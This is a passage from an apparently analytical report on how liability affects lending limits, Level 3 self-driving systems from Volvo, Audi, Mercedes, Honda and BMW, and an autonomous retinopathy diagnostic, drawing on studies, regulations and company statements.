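Yet repurchase rates were surprisingly low. Goodman found that even for loans from 2007, the worst year, Fannie Mae made lenders buy back only about 2% of those with full documentation and standard terms. The rate was much higher for riskier loans, but lenders had stopped making those. She names three worries that kept lenders cautious anyway.

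Lenders feared that if a borrower defaulted, the loan buyer would search the file for a small error. Borrowers with low credit scores default more often, so setting a minimum score reduces the number of files that buyers examine. Loans for more than 80% of the house's value carried a second risk because they needed private mortgage insurance. If the insurer found an error and cancelled the policy, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac automatically made the lender buy back the loan.

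Lenders also worried about lawsuits. The Justice Department used the False Claims Act against lenders that had wrongly certified loans for government insurance, and a lender that lost such a case owed three times the damages plus $5,000 to $11,000 for each claim. McCoy and Wachter note that by October 2015 the federal government had recovered more than $5 billion in these and other housing and mortgage fraud cases. The last worry, the high and unpredictable cost of managing loans in arrears, was unrelated to liability and would have led to some overlays by itself.

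Lenders also took more care over each loan. The average underwriter went from handling about 180 applications a month in 2002 to 34 in 2015, which Goodman converts to roughly one hour per loan and then five. Shavell's theory predicts that strict liability leads to both more care and less activity.

Large banks, which had the most to lose, pulled back the most. Some left government-insured lending and others imposed overlays, and thinly capitalised non-bank lenders took much of the business. These firms had no old loans for buyers to send back, and little capital at risk if buyers sent back new ones. New capital rules in the same years gave banks a separate reason to retreat, so liability does not account for the whole shift. Still, the pattern fits the theory, because lenders gave the same assurances regardless of their capital, and those with more capital narrowed their lending more. Because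 non-banks took much of the business, a borrower whom a bank turned away could often find a lender elsewhere, so overlays at individual firms overstate how far the market as a whole narrowed.

It is hard to tell how many loans lenders refused for fear of liability. Goodman found that lenders made 1.4% fewer loans in 2015 than in 2001 to borrowers with credit scores above 700, and 64.9% fewer to those with scores below 660. If loans to every group had fallen by only 1.4%, lenders would have made about 1.1 million more loans in 2015. She warns that such estimates are probably too high, since people with low scores may also have wanted fewer mortgages after watching friends lose their homes. McCoy and Wachter cite a more direct test by Hartman-Glaser and colleagues, who found that changes in the probability of a repurchase demand explained the tightening of lending standards.

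### Relief from 2013, and whether lenders loosened

The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, acknowledges that the two companies used to have wide discretion over what counted as a defect and what the lender had to do about it. It writes that the resulting uncertainty can lead lenders to add more overlays, which are credit requirements stricter than the companies' own. From January 2013 the companies gave up most claims against lenders over underwriting once a borrower had made 36 monthly payments on time. A borrower who has paid for three years could evidently afford the loan at the start, so a later default is weak evidence that the lender made a mistake.

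The companies then made more concessions. In 2014 they began to allow up to two payments that were 30 days late, in 2015 they finished a catalogue of defects with a remedy for each, and in 2016 they agreed to let a neutral third party settle disputes. According to Fannie Mae's *Enforcement Relief for Breaches of Certain Representations and Warranties* (2025), a lender can now also get relief without waiting three years if Fannie Mae reviews the full loan file and finds it acceptable. A lender's liability for some breaches never expires, including misrepresentation, inaccurate data, defective title and violations of lending law.

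If fear of repurchase had caused the overlays, relief should have loosened them. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Urban Institute Seeks 2-Year Sunset on GSE Reps And Warranties* (October 2013) quoted Goodman as predicting that credit would widen very little until someone solved the repurchase problem. She later tracked the share of each quarter's new loans expected to default, given the borrowers' credit scores, debts and deposits and the type of loan. That share was 12.3% in 2001, a year of reasonable standards, and 16.5% in 2006. In the second quarter of 2016, with the relief nearly complete, it was 5.1%.

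That was early to judge, since the first loans under the new terms had only just reached 36 payments, but more recent figures do not show much loosening either. The Mortgage Bankers Association, the lenders' trade group, publishes an index of credit availability based on the lending criteria of more than 95 lenders and loan investors, with March 2012 set at 100. The index rose for much of the 2010s, but lenders tightened sharply when the pandemic began. In June 2026 it stood at 105.8, according to the association's *Mortgage Credit Availability Decreased in June* (2026). The most relevant part of the index here covers conforming loans, which are small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy. *Mortgage Credit Availability Decreased in December* (2026) put that part at its lowest level since the series began in 2011, which was before any lender had received relief.

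The Pew Charitable Trusts (2026) found a similar result in loan data. Lenders made about 1.08 million home-purchase loans to people with credit scores of 601 to 660 in 2000, and 293,000 in 2025.

None of these series measures overlays alone. The index combines lenders' own rules with those of Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and other investors, and the fall in loans also reflects house prices and interest rates. Credit might have been even tighter without the relief. But there is decent evidence that a rise in liability narrowed lending after 2008, and no comparable evidence that the relief widened it again.

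One reason may be that the relief left a good deal of liability in place. The lender is still liable during a loan's first three years, and its liability for some breaches never expires. American Banker's *Lenders are taking more repurchase demands to court* also reports that repurchase demands rose again after the pandemic refinancing boom, and that lawsuits over them revived. Demands had fallen back by the end of 2025, but lenders had seen that loan buyers could still make them in large numbers.

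The average cost of this liability now looks small. Milliman, a consultancy, estimates from a model that the repurchase risk on loans from early 2026 is 0.168% at Fannie Mae and 0.252% at Freddie Mac. If a lender lost a quarter of the loan's value on each repurchase, the expected cost on a $400,000 loan sold to Fannie Mae would be 0.00168 × $100,000, or $168. That would not justify refusing many borrowers. But it is an average over loans that passed the lenders' overlays, and the borrowers whom the overlays exclude would default more often.

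### A threshold at 43% of income

The best evidence comes from a change in the law that raised liability for some loans but not for similar ones. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required lenders to make a reasonable, good-faith judgement that a borrower could repay. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, wrote the detailed rule, which took effect on 10 January 2014. If a lender broke the rule, the borrower could sue within three years, or raise the violation at any time in response to a foreclosure. The CFPB estimated average damages at almost $30,000 for a suit within three years and more than $50,000 for a claim raised in a foreclosure, plus legal costs for both sides.

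Lenders could avoid nearly all of this risk by making "qualified mortgages". The Congressional Research Service's *The Ability-to-Repay Rule* explains that an ordinary-priced qualified mortgage gave the lender a safe harbour, so a borrower's suit would fail unless the loan turned out not to qualify. One condition was a debt-to-income ratio of no more than 43%. A lender could still make a loan at 44%, but would have to defend its judgement in court if the borrower sued.

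Loans that Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac could buy were temporarily exempt from the 43% condition, so in practice it mainly affected jumbo loans, which are too large for the two companies to buy. Lenders became easier to sue over jumbo loans above 43%. Those loans can be compared with jumbo loans at or below 43% and with conforming loans that had the same ratios.

DeFusco, Johnson and Mondragon (2019), in *Regulating Household Leverage*, used all three groups in a sample of about 1.2 million loans from 2010 to 2015. Before 2014, average interest rates on jumbo loans with debt-to-income ratios above and below 43% were usually within 0.05 percentage points of each other. In the month the rule took effect, rates above the threshold rose by 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points relative to those below. The increase began at exactly 43% and was about the same at 44% as at 50%. If lenders had become more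 worried about indebted borrowers, rates should have climbed gradually with the ratio. Subtracting the change among conforming loans barely altered the estimate.

That increase roughly matches the CFPB's estimate that expected lawsuits would add 3 to 10 basis points to the cost of a loan, so lenders passed on the cost and perhaps a little more. A borrower who refinanced after five years would pay an extra $1,700 to $2,600 on an average jumbo loan of about $640,000.

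The loans that disappeared were harder to count, because nobody can observe how many jumbo loans lenders would have made in 2014 without the rule. DeFusco and colleagues estimated that number from the change in conforming loans. To use invented numbers, suppose that in 2013 lenders made 8 jumbo loans with a ratio of 45% for every 100 with ratios of 38% or less. Suppose also that the same figure for conforming loans rose from 10 in 2013 to 11 in 2014. Without the rule, jumbo lenders should then have made 9 such loans per 100 in 2014. If they made only 5, then 4 are missing. DeFusco and colleagues repeated the calculation for every ratio up to 50%. They also tested the method on the years 2000 to 2013, before the rule existed, and the median error was less than 1%.

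About 35% of the fixed-rate jumbo loans expected above a 43% debt-to-income ratio in 2014 were missing. Of the expected loans, 20% moved just below the threshold, as borrowers took smaller loans or made larger deposits, and 15% disappeared. Some of the borrowers in that 15% had switched to adjustable-rate loans, whose lower initial rates reduce the ratio. With adjustable-rate loans included, an estimated one-third of the loans moved below the threshold and 10% disappeared. The fixed-rate estimate amounts to at least $600 million of lost lending in a year, about 2% of the jumbo market.

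Higher rates can't explain a fall of this size. Earlier research suggests that a rate increase of 10 to 15 basis points would lead borrowers to reduce their loans by at most 0.45%. The average jumbo borrower above the threshold had a debt-to-income ratio of 45% and a loan of $622,000, and would have had to borrow 4.4% less to reach 43%. DeFusco and colleagues conclude that most of the fall happened because lenders would no longer make the loans.

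Liability is the most plausible explanation here, because the rule did not forbid loans above 43%, the software could assess a borrower at 44% as well as one at 43%, and the loans were about as profitable before the change. However, the estimate covers only the first year, before any borrower had sued and before lenders could know how courts would treat them. Lenders might have returned to these loans once the risk became clearer, as the carmaker in the earlier example let its system drive in rain again once it had the radar.

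### Why lenders refused when they could have charged more

Lenders turned some borrowers away, although in simple theory they should only have needed to add a surcharge. DeFusco and colleagues attribute the refusals partly to the use of brokers. A lender's defence in court depends on its paperwork, but many lenders rely on brokers or other outside firms to collect payslips and tax returns. These lenders cannot easily tell whether the work was done well, but may have to pay if it was not. A lender that collects the documents itself knows what its files contain and can lend for a modest surcharge.

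The data fit this account. After January 2014, the share of high-ratio jumbo loans that came through brokers and other third parties fell by about 30 percentage points relative to loans below the threshold. Selling a loan creates the same problem, because the buyer takes on the liability without having seen the documents being gathered. The share of high-ratio loans that lenders sold to other investors also fell, by about 5 points, though this estimate is less certain. DeFusco and colleagues could not identify individual lenders, so they treat this explanation as one contributing cause.

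Liability narrowed lending most at firms that relied on work they couldn't check. Such a lender has to assume a higher *q* in the rule *m > βqL* than one that has the same borrowers but knows its own files better.

The reduction in lending did little to prevent defaults. Jumbo loans from 2005 to 2008 with debt-to-income ratios above 43% had not defaulted noticeably more often than those just below. Across the whole market, though, borrowers with higher ratios did default more. DeFusco and colleagues therefore also estimate that, if the rule had covered every loan before the crisis, it would have cut the five-year default rate on loans from 2007 by about 0.2 percentage points, when the actual rate was as high as 24%. A lower threshold might have prevented more defaults, but it would also have shut out more borrowers.

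Lenders also had debt-to-income limits above 43% that did not come from liability. Before 2014, jumbo loans were already much rarer above 45%. Fannie Mae's program at the time rejected most conforming loans above that ratio. Many lenders ran jumbo loans through the same program as a first check or copied its rules, even though Fannie Mae could not buy those loans and bore no risk on them.

The CFPB dropped the 43% limit before the exemption for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac ran out. A December 2020 rule, mandatory from 1 October 2022, replaced it with a price test. Most first mortgages now qualify if their annual percentage rate is less than 2.25 percentage points above the average rate for prime borrowers, and the full safe harbour applies to loans less than 1.5 points above it. The lender must still consider the borrower's debts and income, but no ratio between them disqualifies a loan. The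 new test may make lenders more likely to refuse some risky borrowers, because adding a large surcharge can push a loan over the price limit and remove the lender's protection.

### Waivers for data the software has checked

Fannie Mae went further in late 2016, when it began waiving some of lenders' assurances on the day it buys a loan. A lender can have Desktop Underwriter check a borrower's income, employment or assets against reports from outside suppliers. If the program confirms the income, Fannie Mae gives up its claims over the lender's income calculation and the integrity of the data in the report. If the program confirms employment, Fannie Mae gives up claims over whether the borrower still had the job on the day the loan closed. The income waiver removes a large source of risk for lenders. Freddie Mac reported that income errors were the most common reason for its repurchase demands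 in 2025.

Fannie Mae grants the waiver for an item only if the program reports the item as validated, the lender settles every condition in the program's findings, and the loan closes by a given date. A lender that comes across conflicting information must investigate, and it loses the waiver if the investigation would have changed what it entered. The waiver applies to each item separately, so a lender can be free of liability for one borrower's salary and still be liable for her partner's, or for an undisclosed second mortgage.

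Fannie Mae offers similar terms for outside tools that calculate the income of self-employed borrowers, provided the lender does not manually override the tool's result. Under the older arrangement, the lender's staff could set aside the program's recommendation. Fannie Mae takes the loss under these terms and does not allow employees that discretion, presumably because it has tested the tool and cannot test every employee.

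These waivers come close to the test proposed earlier for AI agents, in which a company sells the same product with and without an indemnity. Under the same program, the same lender makes some loans with validated income and others without. If fear of repurchase still drives overlays, lenders should accept lower credit scores on the validated loans. The comparison would have to adjust for steady salaries, which make a borrower's income easier to validate and the loan safer.

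### Liability for saying no

The liabilities described so far arise from loans that lenders made. Discrimination law can also make lenders liable for loans they refuse, which can lead them to loosen their limits. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bars lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. For almost 50 years the regulation under the Act also recognised disparate impact, which means that a rule can be unlawful because it falls much harder on one group, even if nobody intended that. A minimum credit score of 660 is an obvious rule to challenge on this ground, because Black and Hispanic applicants have lower scores on average, as Goodman notes. A lender could defend the rule by showing a business need for it, but that is harder if Fannie Mae accepts 620.

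The federal government withdrew this liability in 2026. The CFPB published a final rule on 22 April, in force from 21 July, under which the Act no longer covers disparate impact (Husch Blackwell, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing such claims (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, August 2026). Two community groups sued over the CFPB's rule on 29 October, according to a statement from the National Consumer Law Center, which helps to represent them (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026).

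Mortgage lenders still face the risk. KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026) points out that the rule leaves unchanged both the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, and state disparate-impact laws. Place reported in September, in *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* (2026), that California's legislature had passed a bill to strengthen state enforcement. A lender that operates nationwide may therefore keep its old safeguards. If lenders react, the theory predicts tighter limits, because a strict lending rule that excludes more of one group now carries less legal risk.

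The Equal Credit Opportunity Act also requires a lender that rejects an applicant to give the specific reasons, or to tell the applicant how to get them. The CFPB said in 2022 that the complexity of a lender's algorithm does not excuse it from this duty. The 2026 rule made three major changes, to disparate impact, the ban on discouraging applicants and special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups, but none to the duty to give reasons. The Act itself imposes that duty, and the CFPB cannot amend the Act.

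The duty to give reasons limits how a lender can use an AI model that predicts defaults well but whose results its staff cannot explain. The lender breaks the law if it uses the model to refuse people, but it has no duty to give reasons when the model approves them. It could let the model approve applicants by itself and pass everyone else to an employee, who would have to find her own reasons before refusing anyone.

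## Carmakers' promises and the first eyes-off cars, 2015 to 2024

Unlike mortgage lenders, on whom Congress and the loan buyers imposed liability, several carmakers volunteered for it. In October 2015 Håkan Samuelsson, then chief executive of Volvo Cars, promised in Washington that the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was driving itself. Volvo Cars' announcement of the speech, *US urged to establish nationwide Federal guidelines for autonomous driving*, called Volvo one of the first carmakers to make such a promise. In the same few days Google and Mercedes told the American television programme *60 Minutes* that they would accept liability if their technology was at fault, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Who's at fault when a self-driving car crashes*.

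Audi made a similar promise in 2017. Neither Volvo nor Audi ever let a private buyer use an eyes-off car, but the details of the two cases point to causes other than liability.

### Volvo's promise had no car to apply to

When Samuelsson spoke, Volvo did not sell a car that could drive itself. It was preparing a trial called Drive Me, which it had announced in 2013. Volvo Cars' *Volvo Car Group initiates world unique Swedish pilot project with self-driving cars* describes a plan for customers to use the cars on about 50 km of selected roads in and around Gothenburg, starting by 2017. Volvo set the 50 km limit before it made the promise, so the promise cannot have caused the limit.

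Volvo had planned to put 100 self-driving cars on those roads. By December 2017, when the first two families received their cars, the plan had changed to involve 100 people over four years. The cars were ordinary XC90s with extra cameras and sensors to monitor the families. Volvo Cars announced that the drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel and supervise at all times. This was Level 2 driving, where the driver is responsible, so the 2015 promise did not cover it.

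Marcus Rothoff, who ran Volvo's autonomous driving programme, explained the change in Automotive News Europe's *Volvo's Drive Me takes detour on road to full autonomy* (2017). He said sensors and processors were improving so fast that Volvo wanted to choose its set as late as possible, and the car's electrical architecture had turned out to be much harder than expected. Volvo also worried about launching an expensive feature that customers would not trust or value, and Samuelsson had put the cost of Level 4 at close to $10,000 a car. These reasons concerned capability and revenue. Rothoff did not mention liability, but Volvo had promised to pay for crashes and was unlikely to name their cost as its reason for delay.

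Volvo Cars tried again in 2022 with Ride Pilot, an eyes-off system it planned to introduce first in California. The company again said it would take responsibility for the driving. It told InsideEVs that the feature would work only on certain urban highways with barriers, under limited conditions.

The new cars carried Luminar's lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Volvo ended the contract in November 2025, and Luminar filed for bankruptcy a month later. In July 2026 Volvo confirmed that it had given up lidar-based functions for two models, as reported in Electrek's *Volvo drops lidar for good on EX90 and ES90, pays owner compensation* (2026). Volvo gave Norwegian owners 18,000 kroner each, about $1,900, for the missing feature, but never compensated customers for a crash under its 2015 promise.

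### Audi's system stayed switched off

In July 2017 Audi presented an A8 saloon with Traffic Jam Pilot, which it called the first system in the world to enable Level 3 driving (Audi, 2017). The system would drive at up to 60 km/h in nose-to-tail traffic on motorways with a physical barrier between the two directions. The car magazine carsales called this a "very narrow set of circumstances".

In CarAdvice's *Audi to take full responsibility in event of autonomous vehicle crash*, Thorsten Leonhardt, who led Audi's early development of automated driving, described how the company would pay. If the driver had used the system as intended and the car was in control, the driver would go to his own insurer, the insurer would compensate the victims, and Audi would reimburse the insurer. A recorder in the car stored sensor data and when the system went on and off, so Audi could check a driver's claim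 that the car had been in control. Another Audi representative told GoAuto (2017) that the company was responsible when its functions malfunctioned.

In May 2020 Audi confirmed that this generation of the A8 would never get Level 3. In a statement that appears in Autovista24's *Audi A8 will not feature level 3 autonomy* (2020), Audi explained that no country's rules yet allowed approval of such a function in a series-production car, and that development was complex and expensive. It added that the A8 had used up much of its model life, and that Audi had to weigh how many buyers in each country would order the system.

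A month later a United Nations forum adopted Regulation 157, which permitted lane-keeping systems up to 60 km/h on roads with a barrier between the two directions. Those were almost exactly the limits Audi had planned. But according to GoAuto, cars bought before the function arrived could not have been upgraded, so Audi could have sold it only in the model's last years. The lack of approval was enough to keep the system off until 2020, whatever Audi thought about lawsuits, and the model's age and the cost can explain why it stayed off afterwards.

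### How a Level 3 car takes the driving and gives it back

Mercedes's Drive Pilot follows the same sequence the A8's system would have. Mercedes-Benz's *Introducing DRIVE PILOT* (2023) describes the design before the launch.

The driver can switch the system on only after the car has confirmed that its own parts work and that the road, traffic and weather are suitable. The road must be a divided highway with at least two lanes each way, no intersections, and lane markings that the sensors can detect. Traffic must be moderate to heavy. The system is unavailable where there are tunnels, toll booths, traffic lights or roadworks, and in heavy rain, snow, fog or ice. The car must also confirm its location in two independent ways, by corrected satellite positioning and by comparing the signs, poles and guardrails around it with those on a high-definition map.

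If all the checks pass, the car signals that Drive Pilot is available. The driver presses a control on the steering wheel, and the car adjusts its distance from the car ahead and centres itself in the lane before it takes over. The driver may then read or watch a film but may not sleep or leave the seat. A camera monitors the driver, and the car gives increasingly urgent warnings if the driver nods off.

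The car signals the driver to take over when it nears the end of its permitted stretch, the weather worsens, a part fails, it loses the lane markings for too long, or its microphones and cameras detect an approaching emergency vehicle. A red light pulses, the film stops, and the car adds sounds or vibrations. Regulation 157 normally requires the car to give the driver at least ten seconds before it starts to stop by itself. It keeps driving during that time. It also brakes or steers around sudden hazards itself, because Mercedes designed the system not to rely on the driver in an emergency.

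If nobody responds, the car slows to a controlled stop with its hazard lights on, calls for help and unlocks its doors. Audi's system would have stopped in its lane. Honda's can also change lanes and pull over to the hard shoulder where there is one.

In ten seconds a car covers 167 m at 60 km/h, 264 m at 95 km/h and 361 m at 130 km/h. The car can allow for that distance as it nears the end of a mapped stretch, but not when it comes upon a stationary lorry. Braking firmly, at 6 metres per second squared, it needs about 23 m to stop from 60 km/h, 58 m from 95 km/h and 109 m from 130 km/h, excluding reaction time. A higher speed limit therefore requires sensors that reliably recognise an obstacle several times farther away.

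### The systems that reached customers

Honda released the first eyes-off car in March 2021. Japan had already written standards for Level 3 equipment, which Honda (2020) summarised. The equipment must not operate unless every approved condition holds. It must also monitor the driver, keep driving safely until the driver takes over, or stop if the driver does not, and record when it was on. Each maker's conditions, such as road type, weather and speed, depend on what its system can do. According to Autocar Professional's *Honda gets green signal for mass production of Level 3 autonomous cars* (2020), Honda's approval covered speeds up to 50 km/h.

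Mercedes followed in Germany in 2022. California's motor vehicle department then gave the company a permit to sell the system in the state (California DMV, 2023), and Nevada also certified it. BMW began selling its Personal Pilot in Germany in 2024. The table compares the systems' limits.

| System | Top speed | Roads and traffic | Weather and light | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Traffic Jam Pilot, Japan, 2021 | 50 km/h | Congested expressways | Part of the approved conditions | High-definition, 3D |
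| Mercedes Drive Pilot, Germany, 2022 | 60 km/h, then 95 km/h after approval in December 2024 | Motorways, at first only in dense traffic | No heavy rain, snow or fog | High-definition; sets the boundaries |
| Mercedes Drive Pilot, California, 2023 | 40 mph (64 km/h) | Highways in five areas, plus the interstate to Nevada | Daylight; no heavy rain or fog | High-definition; sets the boundaries |
| BMW Personal Pilot, Germany, 2024 | 60 km/h | Motorways with separate carriageways | Also works in the dark | High-definition |

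Honda also limited the number of cars to 100, for lease only, with a list price of 11 million yen (Honda, 2021). Whatever the law says, 100 cars in traffic jams can do only limited damage, so the cap reduced Honda's exposure regardless of the speed limit. The announcement gives no reason for the cap or the lease. Honda did not promise in it to pay for crashes, yet its speed limit was the lowest of the four.

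Mercedes made the most public promise and went on to allow the highest speed, the opposite of what one would expect if promising to pay led firms to narrow their systems. The comparison is weak, though, because a company that trusts its technology will be readier both to promise and to allow higher speeds. In WardsAuto's *Mercedes-Benz Takes Legal Responsibility for Its Level 3 Technology*, three analysts at the consumer research company J.D. Power interpret the promise as a sign of confidence.

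### What Mercedes undertook

In March 2022 the magazine Road & Track gave the broadest account of the promise, writing that a crash while Drive Pilot was operating would be "Mercedes' problem, not yours" (quoted by the lawyers Nelson and Niehaus, 2022). Quick, in *Mercedes accepts legal liability for Level 3 Drive Pilot system*, took this to cover any accident with the system on, whether or not the driver was paying attention.

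Other reports described a narrower promise. According to Vehicle Dynamics International's *Comment* (2022), Mercedes accepts responsibility for collisions directly caused by a fault in its technology, but not if the driver has "failed to comply with their duty of care". Hope and the J.D. Power analysts also limited the promise to faults or malfunctions. The narrowest statement is in Mercedes's own legal overview, which mentions only ordinary product liability for the manufacturer.

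Three imagined crashes show how much the wording matters:

- The car fails to recognise a stationary lorry and hits it while the driver is reading. Mercedes pays under every version, if the owner's insurer can prove a defect.
- A deer runs into the road and the car hits it. Mercedes itself warns that such an impact may be unavoidable. Under the broad version it pays, but under the others nothing was at fault and the loss stays with the owner or the owner's insurer.
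- The driver ignores a takeover request, the car stops on the motorway, and another vehicle runs into it. Mercedes pays under the broad version, while under the narrower ones it can point to the driver's breach of duty.

Only the broad version of the promise adds much to ordinary product liability. The journalist Harris, in *Why You Shouldn’t Worry About Liability for Self-Driving Car Accidents*, had already objected to Volvo's promise on the grounds that every maker would have to answer for its mistakes anyway. Nelson and Niehaus call Mercedes's commitment "practically illusory" in its impact on American consumers, insurers and liability lawyers. That seems right for the narrow versions, but a public promise might make the company less willing to fight an insurer over a clear malfunction.

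The promise to accept liability costs carmakers little, and Quick reports that Mercedes expected it to help win approval from American regulators. The law firm Skadden's *Manufacturers Won't Bear All Liability For Driverless* (2019) reports that carmakers that accepted liability said they expected it to be very small or non-existent, because the technology would prevent crashes. If they believed that, the promise gave them little reason to narrow their systems.

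### Who pays for a Level 3 crash in Germany

Under German law, victims can claim from up to three parties. The first is the keeper, usually the owner. The Road Traffic Act makes the keeper liable for harm from the car's operation even if nobody was careless, and requires the keeper to insure against it. When Germany amended the Act in 2017 to allow Level 3 driving, it left this liability with the keeper. For crashes that an automated driving function causes, it doubled the cap on liability for deaths and injuries to €10 million.

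The driver is also liable unless he or she can show there was no fault. Someone who was reading while the system worked within its limits has a good defence. But the driver must take over when the car requests it or when it should be obvious that the conditions for using the system no longer hold. Matthew Avery of Thatcham Research, the British insurers' research centre, expects the difficult cases to involve these handovers. He points out in the Vehicle Dynamics International piece that people can take a long time to refocus on driving after the car has been driving for a while, so he thinks insurers will need data showing who was in control.

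The manufacturer is liable for defects, but in practice the keeper's insurer pays the victim first, as Leonhardt described, and then decides whether to claim from the carmaker. If proving a defect from the sensor records cost €30,000, an insurer that had paid €20,000 for a dented car would not claim, but one that had paid €2 million for a serious injury would. The carmaker's liability share would then be zero for small collisions and between zero and one for serious ones, depending on the evidence. The first eyes-off cars drove at low speeds, where most collisions are small, so they exposed their makers to less liability than the headlines suggested.

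The share is also hard to predict, since few crashes have tested the rules. In lecture slides that cite Drive Pilot, Bergmann (2026) calls it a paradox that liability, which is meant to make products safer, can hold back safer products, especially when it is unclear. This kind of uncertainty led mortgage lenders to refuse profitable loans. A carmaker might react the same way, so a small expected payment does not by itself prove that liability had no effect on the limits.

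### What set the speed

The 60 km/h cap in UN Regulation 157 explains Mercedes's first speed limit, but not Audi's or Honda's. Audi chose 60 km/h three years before the rule existed, and Honda's system was approved for 50 km/h under Japanese standards in November 2020, before the rule took effect. Carmakers were already designing for traffic jams, and regulators may have based the cap on what the industry thought it could do.

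The regulatory speed cap rose to 130 km/h in January 2023, but Mercedes stayed at 60 km/h for almost two years afterward, and BMW launched at that speed in 2024. Regulation could explain these lower speeds only through the time it takes to win approval for each new version.

Mercedes-Benz fitted no new components when it raised its eyes-off system's top speed to 95 km/h, so its cars already had the sensors, brakes and computers to go faster. The increase depended on software, testing or a decision to accept more risk.

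The free update for cars already on the road is the best evidence that liability had little to do with the wait. Mercedes said the change would let customers use Drive Pilot more often and for longer. On cars it had already sold, this extra use raised its possible liability payments without bringing in revenue. By the rule *m > βqL*, with *m* close to zero, a company that expected sizeable payments would have kept the higher speed for new cars or charged existing owners for it. Mercedes may have valued its owners' goodwill, but it cannot have expected large payments.

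A low speed limit does not reliably reduce liability either. Audi's system would have handed back control whenever traffic cleared and the car passed 60 km/h, so a driver on a busy motorway might have faced several takeover requests in one trip. Responsibility changes hands at each request, and insurers and drivers are most likely to argue over those moments. A higher limit means fewer handovers but worse crashes, because an impact at 130 km/h has 4.7 times the energy of one at 60 km/h.

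### Forty miles an hour in California

The UN rule has no force in the United States, so it can't explain the American limit. California requires the manufacturer to identify its operational design domain and the common conditions in which its cars can't operate. The permit for Drive Pilot allows speeds up to 40 mph, in daylight, on highways in named regions, and excludes construction zones, flooded roads and heavy rain or fog. Mercedes presumably proposed the speed limit, which the state then made binding.

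The US limit of 40 mph is 64 km/h, close to the original German limit. If fear of lawsuits had set it, it would probably be lower than the German one, because damages are usually larger in the United States. Mercedes most likely engineered and tested one system for the UN cap and then brought it to the United States. A regulator's limit can therefore affect cars in a country where the regulator has no power, and a researcher who treated California as free of the UN rule would be misled.

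The list of regions has a similar explanation. Before launch, Mercedes planned to check the system on every stretch of American highway where it would run, so it would open roads as it finished checking them. California also requires $5 million of insurance or a bond. That requirement hardly matters to Mercedes, but it could keep out a small developer that couldn't pay for a serious crash on its own.

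### One BMW with two systems

BMW's 7 Series comes closest to isolating the effect of liability, because it offers both Level 2 and Level 3 systems in the same car. Its Level 2 system can go 70 km/h faster than its Level 3 system. But an attentive driver at Level 2 protects the carmaker from crashes as well as claims, so the difference may not be due to liability alone. Honda's Legend also had a narrower Level 3 system, which worked only in congestion, while its Level 2 system allowed hands-off driving on the expressway.

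The driver's attention could explain the whole gap without liability, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that at 130 km/h the software makes an error that would cause a crash once in 100,000 km, and that a watching driver prevents 95 out of 100 such crashes. The probability of a crash per 1,000 km is then 0.01 without a watching driver and 0.0005 with one. As in the earlier example, each crash causes a loss of $100,000 and the carmaker earns $30 per 1,000 km. If the carmaker has no legal liability but each crash costs it a tenth of the loss in damaged reputation, crashes cost it $5 per 1,000 km at Level 2 and $100 at Level 3. It would therefore allow Level 2 at 130 km/h and block Level 3.

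Liability could therefore explain at most the 70 km/h gap, and probably explains much less. Neither BMW nor Mercedes, which have since withdrawn their Level 3 systems, sold two versions that differed only in who paid for crashes. BMW's two systems differed completely in whether the driver had to supervise, but they differed less in liability than it seems, because at Level 3 the keeper's insurer still pays first and the carmaker pays only if someone proves a defect.

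## Medical software that decides without a doctor, 2018 to 2026

The carmakers worded their promises loosely, and Volvo and Audi never sold a car that theirs covered. Digital Diagnostics, the American company that makes the eye test LumineticsCore, made a plainer promise about a product already on sale. Michael Abramoff, who founded the company, wrote with Mortensen and Tava in *Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy With Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that it "assumes liability for the performance of the AI". The FDA had authorised the test in April 2018, under its original name IDx-DR. It was the first device in any field of medicine that could make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image or the result.

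### The test and its trial

A clinic staff member photographs each retina twice and sends the four images to the company's server. One algorithm checks whether the images are sharp and show the right area. A second looks for signs of retinopathy, such as small haemorrhages and fatty deposits, and combines its findings into a single result.

*First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems* (2018), a notice from the American College of Physicians, lists the device's two possible results. Either the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see an eye specialist, or the result is negative and the patient should come back in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor, the software gives no result, and the clinic must retest or refer the patient.

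*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind the authorisation. In 2017 the trial enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten American primary care practices. Staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures for the software after four hours of training. A certified photographer then took wider, stereoscopic pictures of the same eyes, plus a scan of the thickness of the retina. Three expert readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded these by majority vote without seeing the software's answers. The company paid for the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software beforehand and kept the results from the company until the end.

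Of the 900 participants, 819 had both a grade from the readers and a result from the software:

| | Readers found more than mild retinopathy | Readers did not |
|---|---|---|
| Software positive | 173 | 65 |
| Software negative | 25 | 556 |

The software caught 87% of the people with the disease. It correctly cleared 90% of the people without it, or 91% after adjustment for the extra high-risk patients the trial recruited. The targets the company had discussed with the FDA for these two measures were 85% and 82.5%. The software caught 47 of the 51 people whose disease threatened their sight. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining the eye directly found 33% to 73% of cases.

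### Where the label's exclusions came from

The trial excluded people with persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters, people who had already had treatment to the retina, and people for whom the camera's flash was unsafe. Digital Diagnostics lists nearly the same exclusions on its current label. The trial enrolled nobody under 22 and used only the Topcon NW400 camera for the software's images, and both restrictions are on the label too. The one clear addition is pregnancy. There is a medical reason to exclude pregnant women, since their retinopathy can worsen quickly and a yearly test might miss the change.

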